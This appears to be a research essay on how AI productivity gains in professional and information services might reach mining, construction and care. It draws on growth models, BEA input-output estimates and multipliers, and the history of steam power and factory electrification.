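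These figures leave out the large effect of displaced workers taking other jobs, because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed. In their example, labour gets about two thirds of GDP, and half of that goes to cognitive work. If everyone in cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. Even with no extra equipment, the same formula would then give a GDP gain of about 48 percent. Retraining lawyers as electricians and nursing aides would take years, and many would refuse or do the work badly. Still, automation could help construction and care by moving workers into them, whatever those industries buy.

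If machines did 95 percent of tasks with unlimited productivity, output would rise to about 3.6 times its old level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Further growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building.

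### How fast the links could go

In the simulations, automation also speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run two cases that differ mainly in how fast machines improve. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business, growth in GDP per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in this second case becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

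Jones's slides for his May talk give somewhat faster growth paths, with growth rising gradually to 3.0 percent if past patterns continue and reaching 13 percent if machines everywhere improve like computers.

An approximate test in the paper shows why the two cases differ so much. When the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if this ratio is above one:

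(improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

The automation rate is the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. With the private-business figures, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under one. With the computer-industry rate of about 4 percent, it is about two. Changing only the elasticity, from 0.3 to 0.5, would raise the private-business ratio to 1.3. These ratios are rough, because a different elasticity would change the other estimates too, but they put the private-business case very close to the threshold of one.

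Critics who expect faster growth mostly accept the logic of weak links but doubt that the links will stay weak for so long. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that firms have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar process. Machines improve at a task as they gather data on it, and when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. Automation keeps expanding, and this outweighs the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

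These are theoretical possibilities, and the models don't predict how quickly anyone could gather the data. It is hard to collect in a nursing home at night, or on a building site that changes every day.

The more direct reply is that robots could do the physical work. People would then no longer be the weak links, and the elasticity of substitution between their tasks and the machines' would no longer matter. In a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, a critic predicts general-purpose robots as capable as typical human workers by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The critic also points out that the data Jones uses end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI.

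The forecast depends on engineering progress that hasn't happened yet. The critic also suggests that dementia care may resist automation, but that fast growth doesn't require automating it. This could well be right about GDP, but it would still leave nursing homes with the cost disease, perhaps in a severe form. Robots on building sites also wouldn't be evidence that gains spread through purchases of services, because a robot, like a crane, counts as investment.

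Firms could also reorganise, which would raise the elasticity. Cheap engineering doesn't replace a bricklayer on a house built the usual way, but a builder could redesign the house around factory-made panels, which take more design work and fewer hours on site. Engineering and site labour would become better substitutes than they look today as builders change methods over the years.

Two recent models examine reorganisation inside the firm. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), firms can group consecutive steps into chains that AI carries out without a person in between, so productivity doesn't rise in proportion to AI quality. In the model summarized in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), workers spend the time they save on their remaining tasks and do those better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others,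 and firms may have to adopt several changes at once. An engineer who no longer drafts plans might spend more time at the site catching mistakes. Neither model measures how much this would raise the elasticity for a builder.

### What would decide it

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Better scores on AI tests therefore won't resolve much of the disagreement. It would help more to measure how fast machines are taking over the physical tasks that people still do, how fast they then improve at those tasks, and how readily buyers substitute between inputs. There is little systematic evidence on the first two for construction or care. Economists have studied substitution more.

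Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, estimated it from BEA's annual input-output tables for 1997 to 2013. His equation compares the change in an input's share of spending with the change in its relative price:

growth of the input's spending share = (1 − σ) × growth of its relative price

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is zero, buyers keep ordering the same amount of an input when its relative price rises by 10 percent, so its share of their spending rises by about 10 percent. But strong demand for an input can also raise both its price and its share. To isolate price changes with other causes, Atalay used shifts in military purchases, as *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) explains in its review of these estimates. His estimates of σ between the products of different industries were consistently below 0.2.

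The difference between 0.2 and one substantially changes the conclusions. Atalay attributed 83 percent of the variation in US output growth to shocks in particular industries when he used his low estimates, and 21 percent when he set all the elasticities to one.

Estimates of how easily firms can substitute one input for another tend to be higher over longer periods. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) contrasts two studies of disruptions. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that inputs were complements over a quarter, while Carvalho and colleagues, in the 2021 version of their work on the Japanese earthquake, found weak substitution over a year. Suppliers that escaped the damage can't expand immediately, but prices and deliveries adjust within months and firms change their methods.

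The earthquake study's estimate of 1.2 measures how easily a firm replaces one supplier's products with another's, so it is not the long-run counterpart of Atalay's 0.2. A builder may easily find another engineer but still find it very hard to replace engineering with timber. For substitution between all purchased inputs and the firm's own labour and capital, the earthquake study found 0.6.

A year is also a short period for this question. The US input-output table has been stable over decades, which Acemoglu and colleagues cited in defence of an elasticity of one. This stability suggests more substitution in the long run than Atalay found from year to year. The long-run Baumol effect suggests less substitution, but part of it comes from households choosing between finished products, which is weak evidence of how a builder chooses inputs. I think the short-run elasticity between different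 inputs is well below one, but the elasticity over a decade is unknown, especially for professional services.

A builder's accounts could show how easily services and other inputs substitute for each other. Suppose engineering and other services make up 8 percent of a building's cost today, and their price halves while other prices stay the same. With an elasticity of substitution of one, their share of costs would stay at 8 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would fall to 5.8 percent, and with 0.2 to 4.8 percent. Distinguishing these cases would require a reliable price index for engineering, and price indexes for professional services are weak.

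## What mining, construction and care buy from information and professional services

When engineers cut their fees, a builder's savings depend first on how much engineering it buys. BEA sorts every industry's costs into capital, labour, energy, materials and purchased services (KLEMS). Labour is employees' pay, and capital is the rest of value added, meaning operating surplus plus taxes on production, less subsidies. The other three are intermediate inputs. Legal advice, engineering and software subscriptions are purchased services, so when those suppliers become cheaper, a mine, a builder or a nursing home cannot directly save more than it spends on purchased services.

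### Cents per dollar of output

Over six years around 2020, mines and oil and gas producers spent about 22 cents of each dollar of sales on services and 13 cents on labour. They spent an average of $128 billion a year on services and paid their employees $77 billion, according to DBnomics' *Composition of Gross Output by Industry*, a copy of BEA's figures. Their value added averaged $311 billion a year, or about 54 percent of output according to DBnomics' *Cost per Unit of Real Gross Output by Industry Group*, which implies sales of about $577 billion a year.

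Construction is harder to isolate because the condensed 2009 use table groups it with farming and mining. The group is still a usable stand-in, since industry shares in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) imply that construction produced about half of its value added between 1950 and 2018. The group spent 27 cents per dollar on labour. Farms typically spend only about 12 cents and mines about 13 (DBnomics, *Shares of Gross Output by Industry*), so builders must spend more than 27.

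The closest match for care in the 2009 table is the column for all services, which shows 63 cents of value added and 30 cents of purchased services per dollar of output. The split between labour and capital can be estimated from Foerster and colleagues' data, in which education and health received 9.4 percent of all labour income but produced 6.2 percent of value added. If labour gets about 60 percent of value added across the economy, it gets about 90 percent in education and health.

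| Cents per dollar of output (estimates) | Mining | Construction | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 13 | at least 27 | 57 |
| Capital, including taxes on production | 41 | at most 24 | 6 |
| Energy and materials | 24 | 27 | 7 |
| Purchased services | 22 | 22 | 30 |

These are estimates from broad aggregates. BEA's requirements tables give an entry for each pair of industries and are a better source for exact figures. The care column is the roughest. A nursing home buys more food and medical supplies than a typical service firm, so it probably spends less than 30 cents on services.

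Spending also varies widely within a sector. According to *Input Components by Industry*, coal mines in the 1992 benchmark spent 31 cents of each dollar on labour and 41 cents on intermediate inputs, while metal mines spent 25 and 60. In 2024, oil and gas extraction bought $212 billion of intermediate inputs, compared with $54 billion for other mining, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, another copy of BEA data. Current figures for mining's purchases therefore mostly reflect oil and gas.

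Ireland provides a rough comparison for construction. Its Central Statistics Office, the CSO, reports that in 2025 construction had 15 percent of manufacturing's output, 21 percent of its intermediate inputs and 9 percent of its value added. If *v* is manufacturing's value added per euro of output, then

9*v* + 21(1 − *v*) = 15

so *v* is one half. Construction's value added is then 9 × 0.5 ÷ 15, or 30 cents per euro, and its intermediate inputs are 70 cents. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, the second figure lies between 62 and 77 cents. That is well above the 49 cents of the US group.

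Some of the gap may come from differences in accounting. When one builder hires another, statisticians can count the subcontractor's bill as an intermediate input or leave it out. Subcontracting is common on American building sites, but in the US tables construction buys less than 0.1 percent of its domestic intermediate inputs from itself (Liu and Lin 2026, *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks*). If the Irish accounts include subcontractors' bills, Irish builders may buy no more engineering or software than American ones.

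### What a 20 percent price cut would save

According to Foerster and colleagues, who used the 2015 make and use tables, professional and business services account for roughly a fifth of intermediate purchases in an average sector. That category includes the professional, scientific and technical services defined earlier, plus head offices, temporary staff, cleaning and waste removal, but it leaves out information. Applying the same fifth to mining, construction and care gives the following estimates of how much of their intermediate spending goes to AI-intensive suppliers.

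| | Mining | Construction | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediate inputs, cents per dollar of output | 46 | 49 | 37 |
| Professional and business services, cents per dollar | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Direct saving if their prices fall 20 percent | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Saving including indirect purchases | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Direct saving if all purchased services fell 20 percent | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.0% |

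The third row multiplies the second by 0.2. On the $400,000 house, the direct saving is about $8,000.

The fourth row adds what the sectors' other suppliers save. Across the economy, intermediate inputs take about 43 cents of each dollar of output. If every industry spends a fifth of that on professional and business services and passes on its whole saving, the price *q* of all other products changes by

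*q* = 0.43 × (0.2 × (−20) + 0.8*q*)

which gives a fall of 2.6 percent. A builder then saves 49 cents' worth of a basket in which a fifth of the items are 20 percent cheaper and the rest are 2.6 percent cheaper, or 3.0 percent in all.

In 2009, farms, mines and builders needed about 45 cents of services of all kinds per dollar delivered to final users, counting every round of the supply chain. This total requirement was twice the direct figure of 22 cents. If service firms' TFP rises by 20 percent, the saving is 20 percent of the total requirement, or 9 percent. Service prices fall by more than 20 percent in that case, as in the three-industry example. If service prices fall by exactly 20 percent, the saving is smaller. Dividing the 45 cents by the 1.48 dollars of services that it takes to deliver a dollar of services gives 31 cents, and 20 percent of that is a saving of 6.2 percent.

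The estimates for professional and business services could be too high, because AI probably does little to make cleaning or waste removal cheaper, or too low, because they leave out purchases from the information sector. The last row of the table covers both cases. The direct saving could reach the figure in that row only if every service, including rents, freight and banking, became 20 percent cheaper.

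In care, the saving is small next to the wage bill. Labour accounts for about 57 cents of each dollar, so a 2.6 percent pay rise would cancel the whole direct saving of 1.5 percent. CEIC puts the intermediate purchases of US nursing and residential care homes at $136 billion in 2024. A 20 percent discount on a fifth of that would be worth $5.4 billion, or about $1,550 a year for each of the homes' roughly 3.5 million workers. Hospitals bought $568 billion, so the same discount on the same share would save them about $23 billion. Home-care agencies and social assistance probably save less per dollar than nursing homes, because they do most of their work in other people's buildings.

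All of these figures assume full pass-through, and they would shrink by half or more if each supplier kept half of its saving.

### What the purchases leave out

The use table leaves out a builder's investment purchases. BEA counts a product as investment if buyers expect it to last more than about a year, as Foerster and colleagues explain. It has widened the category several times, adding software in 1999, then research and development (R&D) and original works such as films in 2013.

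If a builder pays $3,000 for a scheduling program that will last five years, that counts as investment, and the table shows no purchase from information. If the builder switches to a subscription at $50 a month, the table shows $600 a year, although the crews use the same program. A rising direct requirement for information may therefore mean only that software firms have changed how they charge. A mining company that pays a laboratory to develop a better drilling method is also investing, so the table shows no purchase from professional services.

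In an upper-bound test, Foerster and colleagues reclassified as investment half the output of the two parts of professional services that produce most software and R&D. This raised the estimated effect of professional and business services on long-run GDP growth by more than 40 percent.

Office work done inside the sector is also missing, though less of it than one might expect, because US statistics classify each workplace separately. A nursing-home chain's separate headquarters belongs to a different industry, management of companies, and the homes are counted as buying accounting and payroll from it. A single home that employs its own bookkeeper records the same work as its own labour. Foerster and colleagues list management of companies among the industries that clearly supply intermediate inputs.

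Two care providers with identical paperwork can thus have different direct requirements when a chain's head office does the paperwork for its homes and a single home does its own. If AI halves the time the paperwork takes, the chain's homes gain through a cheaper input, while the single home's own TFP rises. Counting only purchases from professional, scientific and technical services misses both effects, because head offices fall under management of companies, a separate category, and the single home doesn't buy the work. Some of the "spread" from professional and business services to care in the estimates above would therefore be automation within care companies.

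The estimated savings also depend on BEA's assumption that every industry pays the same price. If accounting firms cut their fees only for large clients, a hospital chain would save more than the estimates imply, and a family-owned nursing home would save nothing.

Errors in service prices also distort measured TFP in the industries that buy the services. Suppose engineers produce better plans for the same fee, and the price index does not reflect the improvement. Builders then use more engineering than the statistics show, so their output seems to rise without a matching rise in inputs, and measured TFP in construction wrongly includes the engineers' gain. Foerster and colleagues checked how large this error could be by replacing the price indexes for computer systems design and some other professional services with ones from the national accounts. Prices in professional and business services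 then rose about 1 percentage point a year more slowly, and measured productivity growth shifted from sectors such as construction towards professional and business services.

### The route through buildings and machines

A gain in office work can also reach the three sectors through their capital, because software counts as investment and engineers help design nearly every building and machine. To trace this, economists need a *capital flow table*, which is like a use table but shows which industries make the buildings, equipment and software that each industry invests in. The latest one available to Foerster and colleagues was BEA's table for 1997. It includes software but not R&D, and they estimate that it misses about 15 percent of today's investment. It also leaves out purchases of used equipment.

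In that table, construction and durable goods manufacturing (machinery, vehicles, computers and the like) produce close to 80 percent of the capital used in almost every sector. Professional and business services supply much less, nearly all of it computer systems design. Builders and machine makers produce most of a mine's capital, so the engineers affect it mostly indirectly.

The model of Foerster and colleagues combines the two tables. Each of 16 private sectors produces with labour, capital and materials bought from the others, and each sector's capital comes from the others as well. Markets are competitive and all elasticities of substitution are one. The authors look for the growth rates at which the economy can expand steadily, and from these they derive a *multiplier* for each sector: how many percentage points GDP growth rises in the long run if the sector's TFP growth rises by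 one point. They measure TFP against value added rather than gross output, so without any capital each multiplier would equal the sector's share of GDP. The full list is

**s** + **Ξ** **Ω** **α** **s**

where **s** holds the sectors' shares of GDP, **α** capital's share of each sector's value added, and **Ω** the capital flow table. **Ξ** is a version of the Leontief inverse that follows capital goods as well as intermediate inputs.

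A two-sector case shows why capital makes the multipliers larger. Suppose builders make all the capital goods, service firms make everything that households consume, neither buys materials from the other, and capital earns a third of value added. When builders become more productive, everyone can accumulate more capital. A third of that extra growth feeds into building, which produces still more capital, and so on. The builders' multiplier is their share of GDP plus

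1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

With a share of 20 percent, it is 0.7. The service firms' multiplier is just their 80 percent share.

If each group now spends half of its revenue on materials from the other, service firms help to produce buildings. The extra effect of 0.5 is therefore split, with 0.17 going to service firms and 0.33 staying with builders. Service firms still make no capital goods, but their productivity now affects how fast everyone's capital can grow.

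The US figures follow the same pattern.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Multiplier | Of which, effect through other sectors and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Information | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate, except housing | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Construction | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Mining | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Education and health | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

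*Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding. GDP here means the value added of the private economy.*

If AI permanently raised annual TFP growth in professional and business services by one percentage point, GDP growth would eventually rise by 0.25 points, and nearly two thirds of that would come through other sectors and capital. With the reclassified software and R&D, the increase would be 0.36 points. Professional and business services have a larger effect on GDP growth than construction (0.25 against 0.17 points), even though they make few capital goods, because they are a major supplier to the durable goods industries that make machines.

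These multipliers measure effects on GDP, so they don't show how much of the gain reaches mining, construction or care. In the model, a productivity gain elsewhere raises a sector's value added only by increasing its capital, and the effect is proportional to capital's share of the sector's value added. Cheaper cranes raise a builder's value added because the builder uses more of them, while cheaper plans leave it unchanged, as in the three-industry example.

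If labour again gets 60 percent of value added overall, the study's long-run shares imply that capital gets about 8 percent in construction, 10 percent in education and health, and 56 percent in mining. An extra percentage point of annual growth in the capital stock would therefore raise annual growth in value added by about 0.08 points in construction, 0.10 points in education and health, and 0.56 points in mining. Together the three sectors produce about 13 percent of private value added but receive about 5.5 percent of capital income. If capital growth rose by the same amount in every sector, they would therefore get about 5.5 percent of the indirect gain from professional and business services, and more than half of that would go to mining.

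The results describe steady growth over decades. Foerster and colleagues study movements lasting longer than 17 years and leave out foreign trade and the transition from one growth rate to another. Trend TFP growth in construction fell by almost 5 points between 1950 and 1980. That fall, multiplied by 0.17, lowered GDP growth by about 0.85 points. Professional and business services have had no comparable swing, so the data contain no past example of the surge in office productivity that AI might bring.

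Computers are the nearest precedent for AI. Foerster and colleagues split each sector's trend in total factor productivity (TFP) into a part common to all sectors and a part specific to that sector. They attribute about 30 percent of the variation in the overall TFP trend to the common part, which mattered mainly in the slowdown of the 1970s. Nearly all the variation since then, including the acceleration of the 1990s, came from particular sectors, above all durable goods, which include computers and electronics. The common part explains 2 percent of the variation in construction and 1 percent in mining. The information technology boom therefore did not visibly raise the TFP trend common to all sectors. In a 2019 draft, they inferred that any gains from general-purpose technologies had not spread widely enough to make sectors' TFP move together.

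That is evidence against computers having made builders and mines themselves more productive at about the same time as computer makers. Gains could still have spread through purchases, since such gains leave the buyer's TFP unchanged. The same study finds large multipliers, which measure how gains spread this way.

The statistical split is also less reliable for technologies that spread slowly. Seventy years of data contain only eight independent observations of trends this long, and the 68 percent range for the common part runs from 10 to 58 percent. Foerster and colleagues note that the method can mistake a common cause for separate ones if a technology takes a decade or more to reach other industries.

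### How stable the purchases are

Every calculation so far uses an old table to estimate the effects of a future change, but input shares can change a lot in a generation. According to DBnomics, US farms spent 20.4 cents of each dollar of output on services in 1997 and 12.8 cents in 2025, after falling as low as 9.3 cents in between. Their spending on materials rose from 34.6 to 45.6 cents. A forecast that used the 1997 share to estimate what cheaper services would save farmers in 2025 would have been more than 50% too high.

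Part of this movement comes from prices. The price of mining output roughly doubled between the lowest and highest of the six years averaged above, according to DBnomics. When oil is expensive, a well that uses the same geologists and software spends a smaller share of its revenue on them. Cheaper services then save it a smaller share of revenue, but no fewer dollars.

The quantities of inputs an industry uses also change at different rates, even within a year, which would not happen if it used them in fixed proportions. In 2024, construction used 9.2 percent more purchased services but only 0.7 percent more materials and 5.5 percent less energy, according to BLS's *Total factor productivity intermediate inputs, 2024* (2025). Health care and social assistance used 8.2 percent more services and 4.9 percent more materials. Mining used less of all three, with services down 8.6 percent.

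Liu and Lin measure how fast whole tables go out of date. They compare the pattern of who supplies whom after rescaling each table so that every industry buys and sells the same total. This removes the effects of changes in industry size and of price changes that affect all of a product's buyers alike. Among 25 economies with a national table every year, using the latest table to predict a later one misplaces 6.6 percent of the pattern after one year, 14.7 percent after five and 21.2 percent after ten. The error grows roughly with the square root of the table's age, so it grows fastest at first.

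This measure misses changes that are proportional across industries. If engineering became cheaper and all industries bought more of it in the same proportion, every direct requirement for engineering would change but the rescaled pattern would not. Direct requirements can therefore change by more than the measured 21 percent. The sample also excludes mining. Still, a 2017 benchmark used to describe 2026 would probably misplace about a fifth of the pattern if nobody updated it in between. BLS (2023) publishes a projected US table for 2032, but prepared it in September 2023, before there was much evidence of how AI would change what businesses buy.

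Broad results depend less on which year's table is used. Foerster and colleagues recalculated their multipliers with the 1960 and 1997 tables and found that their main conclusions held. Changes in individual entries over time matter less when there are only 16 sectors, but much more for a question about one sector's purchases from another.

Another problem is that some recent tables don't rest on national data at all. The OECD had national tables for 52 of its 80 economies in 2019 but for only 20 in 2022, and the United States was not among the 20. For missing years, its compilers may start from an average of other countries' production. Liu and Lin find that the 2022 US table differs from the 2021 one by 25 percent, five times the usual annual change, and closely resembles those of Finland and Australia. In the OECD tables, US construction's purchases from itself jump from under 0.1 percent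 of its domestic intermediate inputs in 2021 to 15 percent in 2022, while Eurostat's tables show 0.03 percent for 2022. Comparing the two OECD tables would therefore show a large but false change in American builders' purchases around the arrival of ChatGPT.

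## Historical evidence: steam and electricity

An input-output table shows how much a cheaper input could save its buyers, but not whether they would change how they work. It can take decades to find that out. Steam engines and electric motors were adopted long enough ago that economic historians have been able to measure what followed.

### Splitting growth into parts

A new technology can raise output per worker in three ways. Businesses can buy more equipment that uses it, which economists call *capital deepening*. The industry that supplies the equipment, or sells services produced with it, can become more productive. Users can also gain more than they pay for, as when a factory owner discovers a better layout while installing new machines. This *spillover* raises the user's own TFP.

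Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, took a method that the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used for computers and applied it to British steam power. In simplified form,

growth of output per worker = (equipment's share of income × growth of equipment per worker) + (suppliers' sales ÷ GDP × suppliers' TFP growth) + everything else

The middle term applies Hulten's theorem to the suppliers. Between 1850 and 1870, railway profits were 2.1 percent of GDP and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 percent a year, which contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Railway receipts were 4 percent of GDP and railway TFP grew by 3.5 percent a year, which contributed another 0.14 points, for a total of 0.26 points a year.

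Crafts calculated the savings from cheaper engine power in mills and mines. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by 9.66 million horsepower gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Spillovers from steam are counted in "everything else", along with gains that had nothing to do with steam, and Crafts did not try to separate them. The method also doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. Investors would have put some of the money into canals and water wheels, and the method doesn't subtract the growth those would have added.

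### Steam

| Percentage points a year added to growth in British output per worker | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines in mills, mines and workshops | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect well after the industrial revolution. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more horsepower than water did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. The effect peaked between 1850 and 1870. Crafts's figures for GDP and labour imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15 percent a year from 1831 to 1873. On these estimates, steam accounted for roughly a quarter of that growth.

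Early steam engines were expensive to run because Watt's low-pressure design burned a lot of coal. In a Lancashire textile mill, steam power cost £20.40 per horsepower per year in both 1800 and 1830. High pressure saved coal but needed stronger boilers, and it paid in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. By 1870 the cost had fallen to £8. Until then, many mills did just as well with a water wheel.

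Mining was one of the first industries to use steam, and mines had engines before Watt. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, pioneered high-pressure engines. In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still had almost half of all steam power, while farming and services other than transport had almost none. Mining therefore benefited from using steam and also helped to develop better engines for other industries.

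Railways are the closest example of a productivity gain that spread through purchases. A builder who never owned an engine could still have bricks sent by train. With steady input prices, TFP growth of 3.5 percent a year would have let railways cut their charges by about that much each year. A builder who spent 5 percent of costs on rail freight would then have saved a little under 0.2 percent of total costs a year. Building the railways, whose capital stock equalled 30 percent of GDP by 1855, also gave builders work, but that was a demand effect.

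Historians who looked for spillovers from steam before 1850 found almost none. Canals had already let Birmingham and Manchester grow, and inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. Later spillovers were probably larger. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the Corliss engine, an efficient design with a smooth flow of power. Water power tied American factories to suitable rivers, and steam let them locate elsewhere. Crafts cites Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's argument that the engine also helped manufacturing concentrate and grow in scale. These benefits, too, went first to manufacturers who installed engines.

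### From one shaft to many motors

A nineteenth-century factory usually took all its power from one water wheel or steam engine. It turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

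Electric motors entered American factories around 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some began to divide machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The last step, *unit drive*, gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. Engineers were already debating it in the 1890s, but it did not become the usual method until the 1920s.

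Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Few owners wanted to scrap working equipment, so the newest methods went mainly into new plants. One shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shaft until 1962. Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which one motor ran several machines. It required machine tools designed to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products.

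Productivity grew faster in the 1920s, when unit drive spread and factories more than doubled their electric motor capacity. In the indexes that Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by 52 percent in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to a new way of running factories based on electric power. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a version of the same essay, puts TFP growth in manufacturing at under 1 percent a year for more than 25 years, then at 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

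*The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* recounts how Paul David used electrification in a 1990 essay to show that businesses need time to learn how to use a new technology. The essay became the standard reply to people puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

### Cheaper power or a better factory

Fuel or purchased electricity for driving machines usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's total cost. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, so the direct saving was less than 1 percent of total cost. Devine estimates that driving machinery, including energy, motors, shafts and maintenance, made up less than a tenth of total cost, and probably about a twentieth.

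If power accounted for a twentieth of a factory's costs and the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, the ceiling formula for complements implies that unlimited free power would have raised output by 5.3 percent. Yet Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor who collected manufacturers' reports, told a meeting in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

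The extra output came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work and move heavy pieces with overhead cranes. Workers could carry portable tools to a large casting instead of hauling it to a machine. Lighting improved, and machines ran at steadier speeds. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

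Engineers and equipment makers had reasons to report successes and not failures, so the 20 to 30 percent figure is probably too high for an average factory. Even a third of it would exceed the ceiling. The formula assumes that the user's methods stay the same, so the ceiling did not apply to owners who redesigned their factories.

Buying electricity from utilities still mattered, because it gave more factories access to motors. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it from utilities. Small manufacturers, many of whom had rented shaft power along with their floor space, could now get electricity for the first time. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend customers motors and do the engineering and installation for free, so its customers got advice on how to use power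 as well as the power itself.

This shift also inflated measured factory productivity. A factory that closed its generating plant and bought power needed fewer workers and less capital for the same output, so its output per hour rose even if nothing else changed. Devine counts this among the reasons manufacturing productivity rose after 1919.

### Which industries gained

In 1998 Arnold Harberger, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguished two patterns of productivity growth. Yeast-like growth raises productivity evenly across the economy, while mushroom-like growth appears in scattered industries for reasons that differ from one to another. A technology that spreads everywhere should produce yeast-like growth. *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* describes a similar view, in which knowledge and general-purpose technologies spread across large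 parts of the economy.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimated TFP growth for 38 US industries, using value added as the measure of output. They counted the effect of better-educated workers as part of labour's contribution, not as TFP growth, which is one reason their figure for manufacturing in the 1920s is lower than 6 percent.

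| TFP growth, percent a year | 1899–1909 | 1909–19 | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1899–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | 5.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Manufacturing | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Metal mining | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Bituminous coal mining | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Construction | 4.3 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
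| Health care, hotels, restaurants and other unmeasured industries | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Whole private economy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Over the full 42 years, TFP growth looks widespread, since TFP fell in only three of the 38 industries. Over a single decade it looks more uneven, and an industry's rank in one period was a poor guide to its rank in the next, with correlations of 0.4, 0.0 and 0.2. In the 1920s, when electricity had its greatest effect, manufacturing accounted for about three quarters of all TFP growth but only a quarter of the economy's value added.

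Mining did well in that decade, but construction did not. Construction's one good period, 1899 to 1909, came before most factories had electric motors, and the estimates for it are rough. No usable sources were found for health care, hotels and restaurants. Their row is the total minus the measured industries, so it includes the errors in all the other estimates and can't show what happened in hospitals or old people's homes.

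In the 1920s, TFP grew faster among builders' suppliers than among builders. It rose by 5.1 percent a year in stone, clay and glass, 4.9 percent in primary metals and 4.1 percent in fabricated metals. In the earlier three-industry example, value added was half of materials makers' output, and builders spent 35 cents of each dollar on materials. With those shares and full pass-through, TFP growth of 4.7 percent in materials would have lowered builders' costs by about 0.8 percent a year, compared with about 0.5 percent from builders' own TFP growth.

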